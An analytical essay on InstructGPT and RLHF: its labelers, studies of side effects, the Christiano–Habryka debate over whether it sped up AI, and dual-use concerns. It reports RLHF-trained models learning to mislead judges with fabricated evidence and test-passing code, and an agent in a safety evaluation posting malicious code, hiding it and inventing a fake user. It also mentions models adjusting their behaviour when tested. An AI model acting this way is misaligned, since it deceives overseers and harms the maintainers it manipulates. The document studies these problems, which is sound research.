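Nineteen of the roughly 40 labelers answered a survey. Of those, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. The researchers selected the labelers partly for agreeing with the researchers' rankings and judgments of sensitive content, wrote their instructions, and answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, most of whom had joined through a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees.

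Ouyang and colleagues write that their method aligns GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves, rather than to "human values", and that nobody could train a system to suit everyone at once. They also point out that customers and end users can want different things. A company might want a chatbot that keeps people on its platform as long as possible, and a model that did exactly what the company wanted could be bad for the people using it.

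### When people prefer worse answers

Later experiments measured whether training on preferences improves the other qualities people want. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (*More RLHF, More Trust?*, 2025) trained four open models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 of Anthropic's public preference comparisons. They tested each model before this training, after supervised fine-tuning, and after either PPO or DPO, a simpler method that learns from preferences without a separate reward model.

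On average, the models became 31% better at recognizing immoral acts, but agreement with stereotypes rose by 150%, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 25%, and leaks of private information rose by 12%. Toxicity hardly changed. These percentages are relative changes; for example, the share of immoral acts that the models failed to recognize as wrong fell from 56.8% to 38.3% after PPO and to 40.3% after DPO.

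Two of these results may have the same cause. The bias test measures whether the model agrees with a stereotype, so "yes" is the bad answer. The ethics test checks whether the model judges an act to be against human morality, and since every act in it is wrong, "yes" is always the good answer. A model that had only learned to answer "yes" more often would score as both more ethical and more biased. Li and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness made the models more inclined to agree with users, a tendency known as sycophancy. That would explain the bias result and make the gain in ethics less impressive.

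Most of the rise in bias and the fall in truthfulness came from supervised fine-tuning. In this experiment, that meant imitating preferred answers written by another language model, whereas OpenAI's labelers wrote the answers that InstructGPT imitated. Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger models, but OpenAI's results give some reason to doubt this, because InstructGPT's truthfulness improved greatly with size. The study shows that preference training doesn't reliably improve trustworthiness, but it is weaker evidence about the 175B InstructGPT.

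Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) challenge the use of preference as evidence more directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They tested whether RLHF makes models more correct or only better at seeming correct. They trained one 7B model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. Those judging programs could run them and write their own tests. All the judges earned more for correct judgments.

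| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, human judgments of this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved of the outputs more often after RLHF, but the outputs were hardly more correct. For the model in the first row, judges chose the wrong one of two possible answers 58.5% of the time, worse than guessing. The models in the first two rows had learned to make up more believable evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the judges' own tests while failing the full set.

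When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more correct and misled people far less. So the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. InstructGPT's reward model also learned from human judgments, so it could have had the same flaw.

How far this applies to InstructGPT depends on the task. A reader can see most of what makes open-ended writing good, and this was the most common kind of request. Preference is much weaker evidence of quality for a summary of a long document. The measured drop in fabrication, from 41% to 21%, also depends on labelers noticing what the models made up. If InstructGPT's fabrications were more plausible than GPT-3's, the true drop was smaller.

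### Whether the method will align stronger systems

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, argued in December 2022 that people should distinguish alignment from its near-term applications. He used "alignment" to mean the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designers want. On this view, the developer decides whether a chatbot writes sexual content, and alignment allows the developer to carry out that decision.

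Christiano worried that companies would use alignment to produce "extremely conservative and inoffensive systems", and that people frustrated with these systems would turn against alignment itself. Stephen Casper replied that he did not disagree, but objected to the general idea that existential safety is a separate field from near-term work.

By Christiano's definition of alignment, InstructGPT's toxicity when asked to be offensive isn't clearly a failure, because OpenAI had chosen to put helpfulness first. Its answer about socks is a failure, because the designers wanted it to correct false assumptions. But the definition also requires that the model is *trying* to do what its designers want, and preference data can't establish this. A model that tries to help and a model that only tries to please its judges will get the same ratings wherever the judges can't tell helpful answers from ones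 that only seem helpful.

This is why some critics say that RLHF hides failures. It trains away behavior that people recognize as bad, which leaves behavior that is fine or only looks fine. Anyone who judges the model by how often it does recognizably bad things will conclude that it is aligned, even if it would behave badly when nobody could check. The critics fear that developers will then see no need for a deeper solution.

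Christiano answered this criticism in January 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He agreed that some things "look fine but are actually bad", but argued that researchers can still study models without RLHF, or train a model with weak overseers and have stronger ones check the results. He thought RLHF made it easier to produce realistic examples of models misleading their overseers. He also doubted that leaving superficial problems visible would force anyone to find a deep solution, because developers would patch them in cruder ways or adopt RLHF later.

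Wen and colleagues' experiment supports both sides. It is the kind of study Christiano had in mind, and it uncovered the failure by checking hurried judges against a reliable answer key. But without the answer key, the same data would have looked like progress. Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model with deliberately planted bad behavior, but it did little better than chance on their own models. So RLHF hides some failures from ordinary evaluation, and Christiano's reply holds only where someone uses a better way of checking.

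In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues say that working on current models shows what works and what doesn't, and that several proposals for aligning superhuman systems use RLHF as a building block. They accept that their approach doesn't directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman systems.

The paper's best evidence that the method extends beyond its training is that InstructGPT followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, though its training data contained little of either. It did so imperfectly. When asked in Swedish for a story about a time-traveling frog, it wrote the story mostly in English. More importantly, people can still check the answers to these tasks, so the results don't show how a model behaves when its answers can't be checked.

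Leike expected more capable models to need different techniques because people will struggle to evaluate some of the tasks those models can do. He wrote in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that developers will then want AI systems to help with the evaluation. Christiano wrote in 2023 that he expected simple versions of RLHF to run into difficulties and perhaps prove unworkable. He considered it an open question whether this would happen before AI had transformed society, and he warned against assuming that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment.

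By November 2026 Christiano was much more worried. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano warned in lectures in Toronto of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, called RLHF a "temporary band-aid" because it rewards a system for getting a high score, not for helping people.

Christiano's example was an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainers got in its way, it hid what it had done and created a fake second user to persuade them that the request was reasonable. This is a clear case of a capable system pursuing its task against the interests of the people overseeing it. But it doesn't show that training on human preferences caused this behavior, since the agent was trying to complete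 a challenge rather than please a rater.

According to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano also said in these lectures that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested and already adjust their behavior to what they think the evaluator is looking for. There is no sign that InstructGPT did this. But inferring that a model is aligned because labelers prefer it assumes that the model behaves the same way whether or not anyone is rating it, and that assumption becomes less reliable as models become more capable.

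In *Paul Christiano*, an interview from that month, Patel (2026) summarizes Christiano's view that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will still help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

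## Whether the research also sped up AI and made misuse easier

People who think AI is already advancing too fast are less happy about InstructGPT's popularity with users. If alignment training makes models more useful, it also makes building them more profitable. Researchers call safety work dual-use when it also helps people do harm or speeds up the development of dangerous AI.

Misuse and acceleration are separate concerns. Misuse means someone deliberately uses a model to do harm, while acceleration means powerful AI arrives sooner, which leaves less time to learn how to make it safe. A chatbot that refused every harmful request could still accelerate AI by attracting investment.

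### Misuse and the choice of how to release a model

Ouyang and colleagues warn in their own paper that a model that follows its users' intentions better is easier to misuse, for example to write convincing misinformation or abusive text. They still let InstructGPT comply with harmful requests, partly because whether an output does harm depends on how people use it. Toxic text, for instance, can be useful as training data for other systems. They add that the same technique could teach a model to refuse such requests, which they planned to try next.

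It's hard to tell how much easier InstructGPT made misuse. Skilled users could already get GPT-3 to do many of the same tasks, so the new training probably helped unskilled users most.

The risk also depends on who can run the model. Ouyang and colleagues write that if a developer publishes it openly, limiting harmful uses becomes difficult without regulation. If only the few organizations that can afford to train such models have access, most people miss out on the technology. A third option is an API, where the developer runs the model and customers send it requests. The developer can then restrict what customers build, watch for misuse, cut off offenders and limit how much text anyone generates. But this arrangement is less transparent and gives the developer more power, since it decides what to allow. OpenAI already sold access through an API, the option that gave it the most control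 over misuse.

These controls work only while the model stays on the developer's computers. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt's finding that a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning made an open model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Nielsen concludes that safeguards inside a model are inherently unstable, because other groups will build versions without them. In *Which Future?* (2026), he compares the problem to fire, which societies dealt with by investing in better materials, detectors and fire codes rather than by making matches safe. If he is right, training models to refuse gives only temporary protection. But withholding RLHF wouldn't have protected people for long either, since cheap fine-tuning can also make a model more helpful to criminals.

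### Christiano's case that RLHF cost little time

Paul Christiano left OpenAI about a year before the InstructGPT paper came out. He defended his earlier work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, two months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

He argued that companies would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered to their profits. In January 2023 he thought RLHF mattered little, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could handle many obvious problems. Safety researchers were also a small part of the field and weren't trying to speed it up, so he expected their accidental contribution to progress to be small.

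Christiano also thought that holding RLHF back would have gained less time than it seems. People would have underestimated language models for longer, then invested abruptly once they noticed. Researchers call this stored-up progress an overhang. He would prefer the first transformative AI to cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because spending would then have less room to jump. He also expected most effective safety work to happen once researchers could study systems close to being dangerous, so he thought an early delay was less valuable. He thought these effects would cancel most of the benefit of going slower. The argument is weaker if early excitement draws in companies and money that would otherwise have stayed away.

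He weighed these drawbacks against the value of RLHF for harder alignment work. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had little interest in its deeper problems. RLHF also provided methods for later proposals such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a human judge.

In the comments, he wrote that he considered the most compelling argument against this benefit to be that most of the follow-up work did not go well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only later, so researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF. He had expected debate to become interesting with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but was off by about two orders of magnitude.

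Christiano later added a footnote with what he called wild guesses about his own influence from 2017 to 2020. He put himself among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not the top 10. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days, which is consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. These guesses cover his part in early language model training as well as RLHF, but not OpenAI's use of RLHF after he left.

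### Habryka's reply and the estimates for ChatGPT

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that he was very confused by Christiano's view so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and credited it with most of that success. He wrote that long after GPT-3's release, Anthropic was the only other lab focused on capabilities that had set up its own RLHF pipeline, and its staff had largely come from OpenAI. He took this as evidence that RLHF would not have arrived as early as it did without the people who developed it for safety.

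Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, mostly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano at first found this implausible, but the two were using different definitions. Habryka was counting all AI spending, including spending inside large technology companies, which he put at $200–500 billion for 2023. Christiano accepted an increase of 2–5% on that total.

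Habryka supported his figure by estimating how much AI investment varies from year to year, and attributing $50–125 billion of the variation to products. ChatGPT would then need to account for 8–20% of it. A reply in the thread pointed out that independent effects don't add up this way, because it is their squares that add. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, there is room for 100 independent causes that each move it by $10 billion:

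$$100 \times (\$10\text{ billion})^2 = (\$100\text{ billion})^2$$

ChatGPT would then need to explain only 1% of the variance, which makes Habryka's figure easier to believe.

| Estimate | Christiano | Habryka |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra AI investment because of ChatGPT | $10 billion is plausible, on the broad definition | About $10 billion |
| How much sooner powerful AI arrives because of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
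| How much of ChatGPT's effect came from RLHF | Little, since supervised training would have done about as well | At least half |

Most of the gap in weeks comes from Habryka's assumption that the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly towards human-level AI than other AI spending, and so would hasten it 3 to 5 times as much per dollar. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race dramatically. By his figures, RLHF's share of the speed-up would be at least 4–8 weeks. Christiano's estimate was a few days, but it covered only his own contribution. Both numbers are only informed guesses.

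Habryka later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50%, after news that it had become the fastest-growing consumer application in history. He was at least as worried that Google and Microsoft had joined the race, because he considered them less careful than the leading AI labs and thought their rivalry would make regulation harder. Another commenter thought regulation might become easier, because large companies often support rules that hurt smaller competitors, and sudden advances can make the public more willing to regulate.

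### Whether supervised training would have done as well

Christiano claimed that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues. Habryka thought this claim was probably the crux of their disagreement. If Christiano is right, RLHF deserves little credit or blame for ChatGPT's effect.

The InstructGPT paper's evidence favors Habryka, since labelers usually preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model. But the supervised model had learned only from answers written by people. A stronger baseline would also imitate the model outputs that labelers liked best. Ouyang and colleagues mention that others could explore simpler imitation methods of this kind, but they didn't test one.

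OpenAI built such models. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces entries from OpenAI's model index, a web page describing how the company trained each model. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with a method it calls FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. It trained text-davinci-003, which came out a few days before ChatGPT, using PPO with a reward model.

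Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting that the difference between text-davinci-002 and its PPO-trained successor, text-davinci-003, was real but modest. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, found an even smaller difference. They tested both models on 21 datasets covering nine kinds of language task, and the two did about equally well on most of them. In one test, the models had to judge a reviewer's opinion of a particular laptop feature. Without examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 was right 86.4% of the time and text-davinci-003 83.8%. With three examples, the scores were 85.4% and 85.9%.

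These tests measure reading skills, which are not what made ChatGPT popular. One of Christiano's critics added that a model's average accuracy on benign questions is little indication of how well it will resist thousands of people trying to make it misbehave.

The comparison between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 is also a flawed measure of what RLHF contributed. According to a comment on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, Jan Leike said that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models. If some of those models had gone through RLHF, then text-davinci-002 was partly copying RLHF's results, and the comparison understates RLHF's contribution. But text-davinci-003 may also have had better pretraining data, which would make the comparison overstate it.

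The index also showed that OpenAI had used FeedME, not the paper's method, for both of the "InstructGPT" models it had been selling, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002. OpenAI had mentioned a difference in a side note to its January 2022 announcement, but many readers missed it. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a writer who had spent months blaming RLHF for odd behavior in text-davinci-002 corrected the mistake.

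A February 2025 post, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, accuses the company of lying to readers, or at least badly misleading them, for ten months of 2022. One reply was that OpenAI hadn't explicitly lied but had done little to clear up the confusion. The reply seems fairer, given the side note, though OpenAI made the mistake easy by using one name for both sets of models.

Customers who liked InstructGPT in 2022 were using models trained by imitation, which supports Christiano's case because it shows that a company could sell a good assistant without PPO. The company still needed human feedback, though, because FeedME, the imitation method, depends on labelers' ratings.

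The next dispute was over the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023, which users knew as Sydney and which became notorious for hostile replies. Habryka cited a guess by the writer Gwern that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and called the result "economically unviable". He argued that, if Gwern was right, RLHF was what made such a chatbot good enough to sell. A commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just trained Sydney badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, though neither used RLHF. Users were also attacking Sydney by planting text for its web search to find.

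People were guessing at how Sydney was trained, so its behavior is weak evidence. Another commenter suggested that the two methods differ only modestly in how well they produce good answers, but more in how well they avoid bad ones. That would fit both the similar benchmark scores and Sydney's troubles. It would also make RLHF more important commercially than Christiano thought, because a large company may cancel a product over its worst replies.

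RLHF might not explain most of ChatGPT's success. Christiano thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with ordinary users and made it easy to try, at a time when few people had noticed how far language models had come. One commenter found ChatGPT much better at dialogue than text-davinci-002. Another thought it was about as good as text-davinci-003, with a worse interface. OpenAI never released a free chat version of text-davinci-002 to the public, so the effects of the training and of the product are hard to separate.

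### How to judge safety research that companies also want

In *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023), Charlie Steiner compares research to the technology tree in a strategy game, where each discovery makes others easier to reach. Whether a discovery is good depends on what it leads to and who is ready to use it. He calls RLHF the "poster child" for the worry that other people will want to use alignment research, but also the best example of why that may be fine, since most of those people want RLHF for its original purpose of getting complicated human preferences into an AI.

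Steiner argues that safety researchers can affect the pace of AI despite their small number. There may be 1,000 AI researchers for each one working on alignment, but few of them choose problems with superintelligence in mind. He guesses that the effective number for work that bears on superintelligence is about ten. He points out that Christiano worked on RLHF for safety before anyone worked on it for profit.

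Steiner worries less about research that makes existing products 5% better than about research that unlocks entirely new capabilities. In 2023, RLHF seemed closer to the first kind. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes how developers moved from InstructGPT's three steps to recipes that, by 2025, centered on large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Much of that training rewards answers that a program can check rather than answers that people like, so it isn't RLHF. Experience with RLHF may still have helped companies develop these recipes sooner, though the order of events alone can't show that it did. If it did, the 2023 estimates, which were based on investment, are too low.

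*Dual-Useness is a Ratio* recommends comparing how much a technique improves the chance of success with how much it shortens the time available. It criticizes RLHF for helping a lot with the kind of alignment that products need but not much with the kind that would stop a superintelligence from killing everyone.

Suppose, for illustration, that an extra year of preparation would cut the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. Losing 4 weeks of preparation would then raise that chance by about 0.4 points, and losing 16 weeks would raise it by about 1.5. The research is worth doing if it reduces the risk by more than that. Christiano and Habryka debated only the number of weeks. Neither estimated how much RLHF had reduced the risk, so even if they had agreed on the weeks, they couldn't have determined whether the research was worth it.

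*Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that researchers must also predict who will receive their ideas and how those people will use them. The main recipients of RLHF were companies selling AI.

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) called practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist". He wrote that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, an earlier Microsoft chatbot that users could easily get to do terrible things, AI would still be getting minor mentions deep inside the newspaper. He admired Christiano's essay but thought it only partially faced up to how much the work would hasten superintelligence. He didn't conclude that people should stop. He was "genuinely torn" because researchers learn most from working on real systems, yet that work speeds up the development of the systems they fear.

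By 2025 Nielsen was less torn, and wrote that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic had probably made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he desperately hoped he was wrong. He thinks the main danger is the destructive power superintelligence would give anyone, so even perfectly controlled systems would be dangerous if many competing owners had them. Someone who thinks the main danger is losing control of AI has much less reason to accept his conclusion.

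A participant in a more recent discussion, *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, sees more benefit in making models useful, arguing that current models are aligned enough for ordinary capabilities work to make them better at alignment research. This argument depends on models staying about as aligned as they are now.

People have also used RLHF's commercial success to argue for spending more on alignment. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, investing in the alignment of existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. That gives companies a reason to pay for alignment even if they don't care about catastrophe. Nielsen objects that companies will then pay for the safety work customers want, and that this work will dominate the field whether or not it is the most important. He suggests that researchers ask whether their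 work makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere, especially in governance and defense. The InstructGPT result is therefore a better argument for companies to fund alignment than for charities or governments to do so, since they can fund safety work that customers won't pay for.
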